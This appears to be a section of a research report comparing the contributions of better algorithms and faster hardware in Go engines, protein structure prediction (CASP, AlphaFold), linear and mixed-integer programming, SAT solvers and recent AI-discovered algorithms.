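Training is the main obstacle to a clean time-leap test in Go. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that the open-source engine KataGo can play at about 2,300 Elo on one processor core, even when it simulates only one continuation per move. The commenter said older engines can't reach that level even on large computing clusters, so the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value. But nobody could realistically have trained a network like KataGo's on computers from 20 years earlier.

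Running a trained network on old hardware is also difficult. Old machines may not have enough memory, and neural engines tend to lose more strength than traditional ones on slow processors. In Hippke's 2020 test, the neural chess engine Leela needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a computer from the 1990s.

The result of a Go test would therefore depend on whether it counted training compute. If it counted only run-time compute, KataGo's advantage would look almost entirely algorithmic. The commenter instead gave most of the credit to hardware, because faster computers had made neural networks practical. Christiano replied that research on networks and on traditional search could still show similar returns to effort, but a time-leap test between finished engines can't measure those returns.

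## What drove protein structure prediction, from the early CASP rounds to AlphaFold?

Better methods produced the large jumps in accuracy, and the methods they replaced would have gained little from more compute. But AlphaFold 2, which made the largest jump, also needed more training compute than most laboratories could have afforded ten years earlier. The share of progress attributed to algorithms therefore depends almost entirely on how it is calculated.

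A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a specific three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take months or years, while reading the order of the amino acids is quick. Structure prediction means working out the shape from that order. Trying every possible shape is infeasible. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a moderate-sized protein might have 10^300 possible configurations.

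### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP has compared prediction methods every two years since 1994. Its organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not published, or are about to solve. Research groups typically have three weeks to submit models, and automatic servers have 72 hours (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors then compare the models with the measured structures.

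The difficulty of a target has traditionally depended on whether it has a relative with a known structure. Related proteins usually have similar shapes, so a program can use the relative as a template and adjust the parts that differ. Free-modelling targets have no detectable relative with a known structure, so a program has to find the fold without a template. The organisers deliberately choose difficult proteins. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out that a newly solved structure picked at random is easier to predict, on average, than most CASP targets, even those with templates.

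To calculate GDT_TS, assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions. They repeat this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and average the four percentages, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. If the percentages are 30, 50, 80 and 100, the score is 65. A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. Differences between scores above about 90 mean little, because laboratory measurements contain errors too.

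| Round | Main approach | GDT_TS on the hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| CASP11 (2014) | Fragment assembly and distant templates | 41 |
| CASP13 (2018) | Deep networks that predict distances | Above 60 |
| CASP14 (2020) | AlphaFold 2 | About 85 |

The 2014 figure comes from *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry under the auspices of the 11th critical assessment* and averages the best of the five models from each of 19 groups. The later figures are for the best models from any group, so the table exaggerates the rise between 2014 and 2018.

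### Fragment assembly and volunteers' computers

Before deep learning, many leading groups used fragment assembly for free-modelling targets. A fragment-assembly program divides the sequence into short overlapping stretches and looks up the shapes that similar stretches take in known structures. It joins these pieces in random combinations, scores each result for plausibility, and keeps swapping pieces to improve the score. After thousands of separate attempts, it picks the most promising structures.

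The attempts don't depend on each other, so a project can spread them over thousands of home computers. Rosetta@home did this with Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. More compute helped it very little. In its scaling test, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.3 or 3 points on the hardest targets, depending on which published figure is right.

Such a search can stall because extra attempts help only if some of them land near the true structure and the scoring formula ranks those above the rest. If the formula ranks wrong structures higher, a longer search just finds more of them.

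Progress before 2018 came mostly on easier targets. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) lists the highlights of the 2006 round, including models that improved on the best single template and automatic servers that were catching up with human experts. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s to 2016, while difficult proteins remained intractable. Computing power that doubled every two years would have grown about 2,000-fold over that time, so faster computers were clearly not enough on their own.

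Laboratory measurements showing which amino acids lay near each other didn't help much either. When the 19 groups also received these in 2014, their average score rose from 40.9 to 42.0.

### Simulating the physics

A program can also calculate the forces between atoms and follow the protein as it folds. Each step of such a simulation covers a few millionths of a billionth of a second, so even a fast-folding protein needs billions of steps, and more compute helps. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory, built a supercomputer called Anton specifically for such simulations, and by 2011 had used it to fold 12 small proteins, of at most 80 amino acids, in simulation.

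Longer simulations were much less successful at improving predictions. In 2012 the same laboratory started from rough models of 24 proteins from CASP and ran simulations more than 100 times longer than earlier attempts. Most of the models drifted away from the true structures. The main obstacle seemed to be errors in the equations for the forces, which extra computing time can't correct.

In 2008, CASP set up a separate contest for refining rough models because its organisers expected that only physics-based methods could supply the last details. In the 2020 round, only four methods improved the starting models on average, and none improved much more than half of them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that this assumption was probably wrong, since AlphaFold 2 had reached higher accuracy directly. They also suggested that refinement may have seemed to stall partly because some refinement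 had already gone into the starting models.

### Clues from evolution

The next advance came from comparing related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can weaken the contact, and a matching mutation in the other can restore it. The two positions therefore tend to change together as the protein evolves. A program can line up thousands of related sequences, look for such pairs, and infer which amino acids are close in the folded protein.

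Simple correlations are misleading because if amino acid A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also seem to change together even though they are far apart. Direct coupling analysis separates direct links from indirect ones by fitting all the pairs at once. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson (2025) traces the field's transformation over the past decade to the rediscovery of this and similar methods, which could predict structures accurately when a protein had enough known relatives.

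The main limit was the number of known related sequences, which faster computers couldn't increase. Growing sequence databases therefore deserve some of the credit that a split between compute and algorithms would give to algorithms. Predicted contacts also improved older methods such as fragment assembly. C-QUARK, a program that combined the two, had the highest average score of any automatic server on 64 difficult targets in 2018, according to *Improving fragment-based ab initio protein structure assembly using low-accuracy contact-map predictions*.

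### The first AlphaFold

DeepMind's first AlphaFold, entered in 2018, used a deep neural network to interpret these clues. *Before and after AlphaFold2* explains that the network read features of the alignment and predicted the angles of the chain and the distances between amino acids. A separate procedure then adjusted a structure step by step until it fitted the predictions.

CASP ranks groups by adding up how far each one beat the average on each target. AlphaFold scored 52.8 on free-modelling targets, and the second-place group scored 36.6. Other groups had also begun to use deep networks, so the improvement that year wasn't due to DeepMind alone.

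Some of the progress came from outside biology. The networks processed a table of amino acid pairs much like an image, and drew on designs from computer vision. AlphaFold 2 later used attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. Counts of the compute used for protein prediction exclude the compute that other fields used to discover these methods.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 was a completely new design. In the 2020 round, its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report. It makes a prediction in these steps:

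1. The program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. It also collects a few templates if any exist.
2. It builds two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each amino acid in the protein. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids and stores information about their relative positions.
3. A stack of 48 network blocks, called the Evoformer, refines both tables. Each block uses patterns in the alignment to update the pairs, and uses the pairs to guide how it reads the alignment. It also checks pairs in groups of three, because the distances must be consistent. If A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C.
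4. The structure module treats each amino acid as a free-floating piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them until they form the protein. It also predicts the angles of the side chains that stick out from the backbone.
5. The program feeds the result back through the network several times, a process called recycling.
6. The network estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is. DeepMind ran five trained versions and chose the most confident result.

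The first AlphaFold learned to predict distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then built the final structure from them. In AlphaFold 2, training adjusted the whole network to reduce errors in the final positions of the atoms.

Jumper and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system to see what mattered, and found that many different mechanisms contributed. These are some of their results:

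| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Leave out BFD, a database of 2.2 billion sequences | 0.4 points lower |
| Leave out MGnify, another large sequence database | 0.7 points lower |
| Leave out both | 6.1 points lower |
| Use only one of the two ways of checking groups of three | Still highly accurate, but less so |
| Skip the final physics-based adjustment | No loss of accuracy |
| Stop repeating the main calculation with different samples of the alignment | Little or no loss, and 8 times faster |

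The two databases largely substitute for each other, so removing both lowers accuracy far more than removing either one. Even with both removed, most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. The last row is an unusually clean measurement of algorithmic progress because the same network reached nearly the same accuracy with an eighth of the run-time compute. With that change, predicting the structure of a 384-amino-acid protein took about a minute on one graphics chip, plus database search time.

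Some proteins need the network's full depth. The predicted structure of one protein from the virus that causes Covid-19 kept changing until near the last layers, while the network found the right shape for another protein within the first few. None of these tests varied the amount of training compute, so they can't separate the effect of compute from that of the network's design.

### Could anyone have trained it earlier?

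AlphaFold 2's main training took about a week on 128 of Google's TPU v3 cores, and fine-tuning took four more days. The total was about 34,000 core-hours, less than a third of what Smith and colleagues later used for a single image classifier, and their chips were newer.

The run could have used at most 7.5 × 10^21 operations, given the rated speed of 123 trillion operations a second for each two-core chip. Thompson and colleagues estimated 1.2 × 10^22, which is probably too high. Neither number covers the whole project, because DeepMind also trained an earlier network to produce extra training examples, made five final versions and presumably ran many experiments that failed.

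This was a small amount of compute for a large technology company in 2020, but it would have been enormous a few years earlier. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 would have needed about 75 years at full speed to perform 7.5 × 10^21 operations, so researchers with that hardware could not have trained AlphaFold 2, let alone tested dozens of variations on it.

Yet protein science as a whole had plenty of computing power. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, passed 10^18 operations a second in spring 2020. At that speed, it took about two hours to perform as many operations as AlphaFold 2's training run. Folding@home had different goals from CASP, and its volunteers' home computers exchange data far too slowly to have trained AlphaFold 2 together. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that a lack of raw compute still held prediction back by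 2020.

Other groups also caught up quickly once they knew what worked. Automatic servers in 2020 were about as accurate as the best groups of any kind had been in 2018. The next year, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reported that RoseTTAFold, a network based on ideas similar to AlphaFold 2's, came close to its accuracy.

OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2 that academic researchers trained from scratch, provides a more direct test of how much training compute mattered. It matched the original's accuracy, and reached most of its final accuracy in the first few per cent of the training run. Much less compute than DeepMind used would therefore have been enough for a large improvement over earlier methods, though not to match AlphaFold 2's final accuracy.

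### Have larger models brought further gains?

For single proteins, accuracy has barely improved since 2022. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report a small gain between 2020 and 2022 and almost none in 2024. They think most predictions are already as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows. The scores are saturated, so a much better model could raise them only slightly.

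Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that, for each single-protein target in the 2024 round, at least one group got the overall fold right. Groups that used AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, or built better sequence alignments did better. The top three entries came from one laboratory, which had put a lot of effort into its server's alignments.

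AlphaFold 3 was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting protein structures. Elofsson compared AlphaFold 3's public server with AlphaFold 2 on the 2024 targets, using the predicted structure that each system ranked first. For complexes of several proteins, Elofsson used DockQ, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a predicted structure reproduces the places where proteins meet.

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
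|---|---|---|
| Single-protein targets (GDT_TS) | About 85.5 | 87.1 |
| Complexes (DockQ) | 0.46 | 0.53 |

A few targets account for the difference between AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 on single proteins, and it shrinks when the comparison uses the best of five models. On complexes, AlphaFold 2 caught up when researchers used it to generate about 8,000 models per target, compared with the five that AlphaFold 3's server submitted. If each model took about the same compute to produce, AlphaFold 2 needed at most 1,600 times as much run-time compute to match AlphaFold 3. The true figure could be far lower, because fewer models might have been enough. Generating more models also improves AlphaFold 3's results, at least for antibodies bound to their targets, so the two systems might not stay level if both did so.

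Extra attempts help AlphaFold much more than they helped fragment assembly, where they added little. AlphaFold's attempts are usually close enough to the correct structure for more of them to be useful, although picking out the best one is still difficult. For antibodies, one group did well in 2024 by combining large-scale sampling with an older physics-based method, though it scored poorly on three of eight targets.

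DeepMind changed the design, the training data and the training run at the same time, so these results don't show how much a larger training run, or any other single change, contributed to AlphaFold 3's gains. Open systems that follow its design, such as Boltz-1 and Chai-1, have reportedly reached similar accuracy, which suggests that the advantage didn't depend on resources only DeepMind had.

In 2022 Meta released ESMFold, which used training compute in a different way. It replaced the alignment with a large language model trained on millions of protein sequences. ESMFold was much faster than AlphaFold 2 because it skipped the database search, but it was less accurate on CASP targets. Two groups relied on language models alone in the 2022 round, and none did in 2024. Yuan and colleagues found no significant benefit from using language models as part of a larger system, though they don't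 think the models did any harm.

The main advantage of this approach may be that it can be used at large scale. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that a newer version, ESMFold2, has generated a vast open atlas of predicted structures. But producing many more predictions doesn't mean that each one is more accurate.

General-purpose AI models take far more compute to train than AlphaFold 2 did, but they haven't made the databases unnecessary either. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether AI agents that write their own code could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, but much worse when they couldn't. They were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

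RNA, a molecule related to DNA, is a useful comparison with proteins because researchers have applied similar networks to it on similar chips. In 2024, deep learning was still no better than traditional methods at predicting RNA structures, and both usually failed without a template. The CASP organisers think the most likely reason is that far fewer RNA structures than protein structures are available for training.

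In planning the 2026 round, CASP (2026) said the previous results suggested a "performance plateau" and shifted its attention to harder problems, such as antibodies, RNA and very large proteins. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins. The team ran several prediction programs side by side on the Tianhe supercomputer and selected the best models. Run-time compute may have helped, but the team also used more evolutionary information, and the article doesn't separate the two effects.

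### Why no single share fits

Two thought experiments based on Thompson and colleagues' compute figures lead to nearly opposite conclusions. The figures rise about 29,000-fold, from 4.2 × 10^17 operations in 2015 to 1.2 × 10^22 for AlphaFold 2.

If fragment assembly had received all the extra compute, it would have gained 1.3 points at Rosetta@home's rate, or 13 if the higher figure is right. Even with the larger gain, the average group of 2014 would have remained about 30 points short of AlphaFold 2 on the hardest targets. Nearly all of the improvement would then be due to methods.

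If researchers in 2015 had known AlphaFold 2's design but had kept their old compute budget, they could have trained it for the equivalent of less than a minute on DeepMind's chips, instead of 11 days. The network would have learned almost nothing, so by this comparison all of the improvement would be due to the extra compute.

The algorithmic share is roughly 35 to 49% when averaged over the two orders, as Shapley values do. This estimate assumes that the barely trained network would have been no better than fragment assembly. It also compares average groups with the best system, and mixes compute used for individual predictions with compute used for training. If fragment assembly could never have reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy, the comparison of logarithms gives an algorithmic share of 100%.

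Neither these percentages nor the 87% from the five-system regression is reliable enough to compare with the estimates for language models or image classification. The evidence does support the narrower claim that, on the hardest proteins, no realistic amount of compute would have brought 2014 methods to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and that nobody could have trained AlphaFold 2 with the compute used for a typical 2015 system.

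## How much have better algorithms sped up classical computing problems?

Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to solve some classical problems by a factor of trillions, but they have made almost no difference for about half of classical problems. In industrial planning and in solving logical formulas, where researchers have run old and new programs side by side, algorithms and faster computers have contributed roughly equally to progress since about 2000. Because these problems have exact answers, progress can be measured directly as fewer operations or less time.

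### Textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, surveyed a much broader range of problems than Grace's six areas. They took problems from 57 textbooks and traced the history of each through more than 1,137 research papers. This gave them 113 algorithm families, each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem. They included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and they counted a new algorithm as progress only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with input size than that of earlier algorithms.

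One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum, a task that comes up in genetics. In 1977, the obvious method was to add up every possible stretch, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within five years, researchers found three faster methods, the last of which goes through the list only once.

| Method | Steps | Gain over the first method, 1,000 numbers | Gain, 1 million numbers |
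|---|---|---|---|
| Add up every stretch | n³ | – | – |
| Grenander | n² | 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold |
| Shamos | n log n | About 100,000-fold | About 50 billion-fold |
| Kadane | n | 1 million-fold | 1 trillion-fold |

If an old algorithm takes n^a steps and a new one takes n^b, the speedup is n^(a − b). A smaller exponent is a scale-dependent improvement, like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, because the speedup grows with n. Faster computers make it more valuable, because people use them on larger problems. With a computer a million times faster, the n³ method could handle a list only 100 times longer, while Kadane's algorithm, which takes about n steps, could handle one a million times longer.

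Sherry and Thompson converted each family's gains into an average yearly rate and compared it with the growth in chip speed between 1978 and 2017.

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% a year |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% a year |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% a year |

The headline range of 30 to 43% combines the table's last two rows. The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for inputs of about a trillion items.

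Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because the first algorithm needed exponentially many steps and a later one didn't. For example, the naive way of building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking up data quickly, takes exponential time. In 1971 one paper cut this to n³ steps and another to about n log n, speedups that no realistic increase in computing power could have matched.

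Yearly averages hide how unevenly algorithms improve. Kadane's method ended progress on the largest-sum problem in 1982, because it reads the list only once and any method has to read the whole list. Researchers improved 34% of known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the share fell because some algorithms were already optimal, researchers had made the easy discoveries, or they had turned to approximate methods.

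A method whose step count grows more slowly could still be slower in practice if that count includes a large constant factor. Sherry and Thompson included these constants for the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the full number of steps, and the results barely changed. A more serious limitation is that the worst case can be very different from the problems people need to solve.

### Linear programming

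Worst-case measures miss most of the practical progress in linear programming. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that an algorithm could solve any linear program without the time growing exponentially, but it had limited practical use and developers soon abandoned it. They had much more success improving programs based on the simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947.

*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes a test on a production-planning problem with 401,640 constraints. On the same computer, the 1988 version of the solver CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59 seconds. All three versions used Dantzig's original form of the simplex method, so Sherry and Thompson's approach would record no progress despite the 43,500-fold speedup.

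The possible plans in a linear program form a many-sided shape, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, lists the main advances of the years around 1990:

- Developers found better ways to exploit sparse problems, in which each constraint involves only a few variables. Programs could then skip most of the calculations that involve zeros.
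- The dual simplex method became a general-purpose tool. It starts from a plan that looks at least as good as the best one but breaks some constraints, and repairs it step by step.
- Steepest-edge rules choose each move by how much it improves the plan for the distance covered, which usually means fewer moves.
- Barrier methods, which grew out of a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, travel through the inside of the shape instead of along its edges. They also make better use of several processors at once.

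Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times faster on linear programs, and faster machines made it another 1,600 times faster. The algorithmic share was therefore 52%. Bixby counted the fastest of three methods for each problem, which is reasonable because a user can try all three. Many people had considered the simplex method mature in the mid-1980s, just before most of this progress. By 2015, Bixby thought there had been little progress since 2004.

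### Mixed-integer programming

Problems that require whole-number answers are much harder, because the best solution to the linear program may call for 3.5 trucks. The solver then splits the problem into two linear programs, called branches, one with at most three trucks and one with at least four, and solves each. If a solution still contains a fraction, the solver splits that branch again. It abandons a branch once nothing in it can beat the best whole-number plan found so far. The number of branches can grow extremely fast, so most improvements are meant to reduce it.

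| Improvement | What it does |
|---|---|
| Presolve | Simplifies the problem before the search, for example by removing redundant variables |
| Cutting planes | Add constraints that rule out fractional plans but no whole-number ones |
| Heuristics | Find good whole-number plans early, so the solver can abandon more branches |
| Conflict analysis | Works out why a branch failed, so the solver can avoid similar ones |
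| Symmetry detection | Skips branches that differ only by swapping identical items |

These improvements reinforce each other. For example, when presolve removes some variables, another technique may be able to remove more. They also overlap, so switching one off may reduce performance only slightly because the others make up for part of the loss. This makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from each one.

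Some of the ideas were old. Ralph Gomory published cutting-plane algorithms in 1957, but commercial solvers relied mainly on plain branching until 1998, when CPLEX's developers implemented what Bixby calls the "theoretical backlog". The timing of measured speed-ups therefore reflects when programmers put ideas to use, which can be decades after researchers discovered them.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran solvers from the start and end of that period on one modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. Among problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were on average 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. To measure the hardware speedup, Koch and colleagues ran the same old software on a Pentium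 III and on the modern computer, which was about 20 times faster. Together, these speedups give algorithmic shares of 42% for linear programming and 57% for mixed-integer programming.

The hardware speedup is quite uncertain. In one test it ranged from 16 to almost 47 times depending on the problem, and a single program ran at half speed when the rest of the modern processor was busy. A hardware speedup of 10 times instead of 20 would raise the algorithms' shares to 49% and 63%.

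Algorithms' shares may also be too high, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores and most of the old programs could use only one. The comparison counts any speed-up from the extra cores as algorithmic progress. If those cores made the new solvers three times faster, for example, counting that as hardware progress would reduce the shares to 21% and 41%. It isn't clear which way to count it, since programmers had to redesign the algorithms before they could use the cores.

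The new solvers' largest advantage is on problems that the old ones couldn't solve. Of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve these. Koch and colleagues excluded them from the 50-fold figure because including them would make the average depend heavily on the times assumed for the old solvers. The table converts their alternative figures into shares, using the 20-fold hardware gain.

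| How the average treats unsolved problems | Algorithmic gain | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 50-fold | 57% |
| Counts them as taking 1 hour | 37-fold | 55% |
| Counts them as taking 24 hours | 335-fold | 66% |
| Counts them as taking 10 days | 1,647-fold | 71% |
| Counts them as taking 100 days | 8,125-fold | 75% |

Extra computing power would have done little for the old solvers. Only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours, so a computer 12 times faster would have brought only those 14 within a two-hour limit. The old solvers usually succeeded fairly quickly or failed, much as fragment assembly did on difficult proteins. Koch and colleagues say that a problem almost always first becomes solvable because of better algorithms. After that, both algorithms and hardware speed up solving it, and once it is easy, most further gains come from hardware.

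Earlier tests also found larger gains on harder problems. Between its 1997 and 2002 versions, CPLEX became about 12 times faster at mixed-integer programs on average, but 528 times faster on those that had originally taken more than 27 hours.

In 2015, Bixby made a much stronger claim for algorithms, estimating that 2015 software on a 1991 computer would beat 1991 software on a 2015 computer by a factor of about 400. This estimate relies on a 1.1-million-fold algorithmic gain, calculated by multiplying the average speed-ups between successive versions of two solvers, first CPLEX and then Gurobi. For CPLEX from 1991 to 2007, this method gives a 29,530-fold gain. But Koch and colleagues report that when Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of those versions directly, the average gain was only 68-fold.

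With Lodi's figure, the total gain since 1991 would fall to about 2,600-fold, and Bixby's two options would be about equally fast. Lodi's figure is probably too low, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit and might have needed far longer for the rest. Still, the factor of 400 was not measured and could be far off.

No similar test appears to cover the years since 2020. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* describes new solvers from companies including Alibaba and Huawei, some of which now rank near the top of public benchmarks. Developers have also begun writing solvers that run on graphics chips, which none of the leading solvers used in 2020.

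### SAT solvers

In their time-leap test, Fichte and colleagues gave three old and three new SAT solvers the same 200 logical formulas. A formula counts as solved in the table if at least one solver in the group solved it.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (1996–2003) | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers (2016–2019) | 124 | 198 |

Better hardware alone and better software alone each added 37 solved formulas. Together they added 111, which is 37 more than the two separate gains combined. Shapley values split that extra gain equally, so hardware and software each get 50% of the total. Averaging the individual solvers' results instead gives software 55%, because the new solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, while the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. The new solvers on the new computer came close to the maximum of 200, so a harder set of formulas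 could have shown a larger total gain and a different split.

Gains from better hardware varied much more between individual solvers than the group results suggest. On hardware twenty years newer, the 2003 solver siege solved 93 formulas instead of 37, while the 1996 solver Grasp solved 76 instead of 73. MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, solved 195 formulas on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than its two modern rivals solved there. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern machines.

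The old group's solvers already used clause learning, the most important idea in modern SAT solving. A basic solver guesses values for the variables, and when it reaches a contradiction it backs up and tries another guess. A clause-learning solver also works out which combination of guesses caused the contradiction and adds a rule against it, so it never tries that combination again elsewhere. Since then, developers have added ways to simplify the formula before and during the search, delete rules that turn out to be useless, restart the search more often and choose better variables to guess.

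An earlier starting point would probably have favoured algorithms. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. Knuth's basic solver solved 6 formulas on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 one, so the newer hardware didn't help. His clause-learning version solved 31 on the 1999 computer and 98 on the 2019 one. But when a separate program simplified the formulas first, the basic solver solved 45 on the new computer, more than the clause-learning version solved on the old one.

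### Faster methods that may never run

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, many of which improved on the best known algorithms. One was a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in every MRI scanner and mobile phone. Since 1965, the standard method, the fast Fourier transform, has needed about n log n operations for n samples. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new number as about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a million samples, that reduces the number of operations by less than a trillionth.

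OpenAI proved a much larger improvement in November. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that about n × √(log n) operations are enough, apart from an arbitrarily small extra power of the logarithm. For n = 2^20, about a million samples, the base-2 logarithm is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method would need about 4.5 times fewer operations, before allowing for constants. The gain grows very slowly with size and would reach 10-fold only at 2^100 samples, far more than any computer could store.

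Users may never see even the 4.5-fold gain, because the proof counts only additions and multiplications, while real programs spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory. The proof also gives no explicit constants for the new method, and Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep using the old one.

Many of the other AI-found algorithms have the same problem. OpenAI also showed how to multiply integers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, but *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) describes this method and most of the other recent ones as "galactic", meaning their constant factors are too large for them to help at any practical size. Sherry and Thompson found this problem to be rare among textbook algorithms, but they named fast matrix multiplication as an exception. They knew of no working implementation of the record-setting methods that followed a 1990 breakthrough.

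A list of improved exponents is poor evidence of how much faster software has become. To estimate how much of the speedup in Fourier transforms or integer multiplication came from better algorithms, someone would have to implement the new algorithm and time it against the old one on problems of realistic size.

### Factoring records

Programs can also get faster in practice without a better exponent in the algorithm's running time. In September 2026, the record for factoring an RSA number (a product of two large primes, of the kind used to protect encrypted data) rose from 829 bits to 862 and then to 896. PostQuantum.com (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

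The best known method for such numbers is the number field sieve. Its standard running-time formula implies that an 896-bit number takes roughly 6 to 7 times as many operations as an 829-bit one. The teams needed enough hardware to perform those operations and software that used it efficiently. Under Sherry and Thompson's rules, moving an algorithm to a graphics chip doesn't count as algorithmic progress, because the amount of work stays the same. But if progress is measured in time or money, the adapted software could account for much of it. Separating the software's contribution from the hardware's would require running the original software on the same machines.

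The records also look less dramatic over a longer period. They added about 20 decimal digits to a record from 2020, or roughly 3 digits a year, while Grace found 5.5 a year for earlier decades.

### Proved limits

Hardware designers can keep adding chips, but mathematics may limit how far an algorithm can improve. OpenAI's November proof showed that any circuit of additions and multiplications by constants needs at least a constant times n × √(log n) operations to compute the Fourier transform of n numbers. Researchers can still look for smaller constant factors and faster memory access, but the growth rate can barely improve.

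Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time in neural networks, now has a similar limit. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. In October, OpenAI found a method that takes about n^2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports on OpenAI's November proof that no method can have a smaller exponent. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the new exponent implies about 1,000 times fewer operations than the school method, but only about 3 times fewer than the earlier exponent of 2.373. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, which would have reduced the operations by another factor of 10 at that size.

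For other problems, the best known algorithm takes far more steps than the proved minimum. The permanent of an n-by-n matrix resembles the determinant but is much harder to compute. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2^n, so this limit leaves room for large improvements.

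Conjectured limits on algorithms can turn out to be wrong. For years, many assumed that the hardest SAT problems need time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026. According to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), the disproof doesn't provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

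Worst-case limits are also a poor guide to how fast SAT and mixed-integer solvers can become on the problems people give them. These solvers already do well on factory schedules, delivery routes and circuit designs by exploiting structure that the hardest possible inputs lack. Koch and colleagues found that each new idea helped a smaller subset of problems than the ones before, but solvers were still getting significantly faster with every release.

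## Does the choice of benchmark shape the measured share?

The choice of benchmark does shape the measured share, possibly by enough to produce most of the published differences between fields. In SAT solving alone, the measured algorithmic share can be 12% or 83%, depending on which problems and years a researcher picks. Some benchmarks raise the share and others lower it.

| Feature of the benchmark | Effect on the algorithmic share |
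|---|---|
| New, with old methods scoring near zero | Raises it |
| Older, with the task already possible | Lowers it |
| Saturated | Can raise or lower it |
| Chosen because it has a long record | Keeps it away from both extremes |
| Problems picked afterwards to show progress | Raises it |
| Methods tuned to the test | Raises it |

### New, mature and saturated tests

When a test is new, old methods often score close to zero with any affordable amount of compute. Whatever first makes the task possible, usually a new method, then gets nearly all the credit. Later gains come more from tuning and faster machines, as Koch and colleagues found for planning problems. A study that starts after the breakthrough will therefore find a lower algorithmic share than one that starts before it. Similarly, the estimated rate of progress in image classification varies more than tenfold depending on the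 target accuracy.

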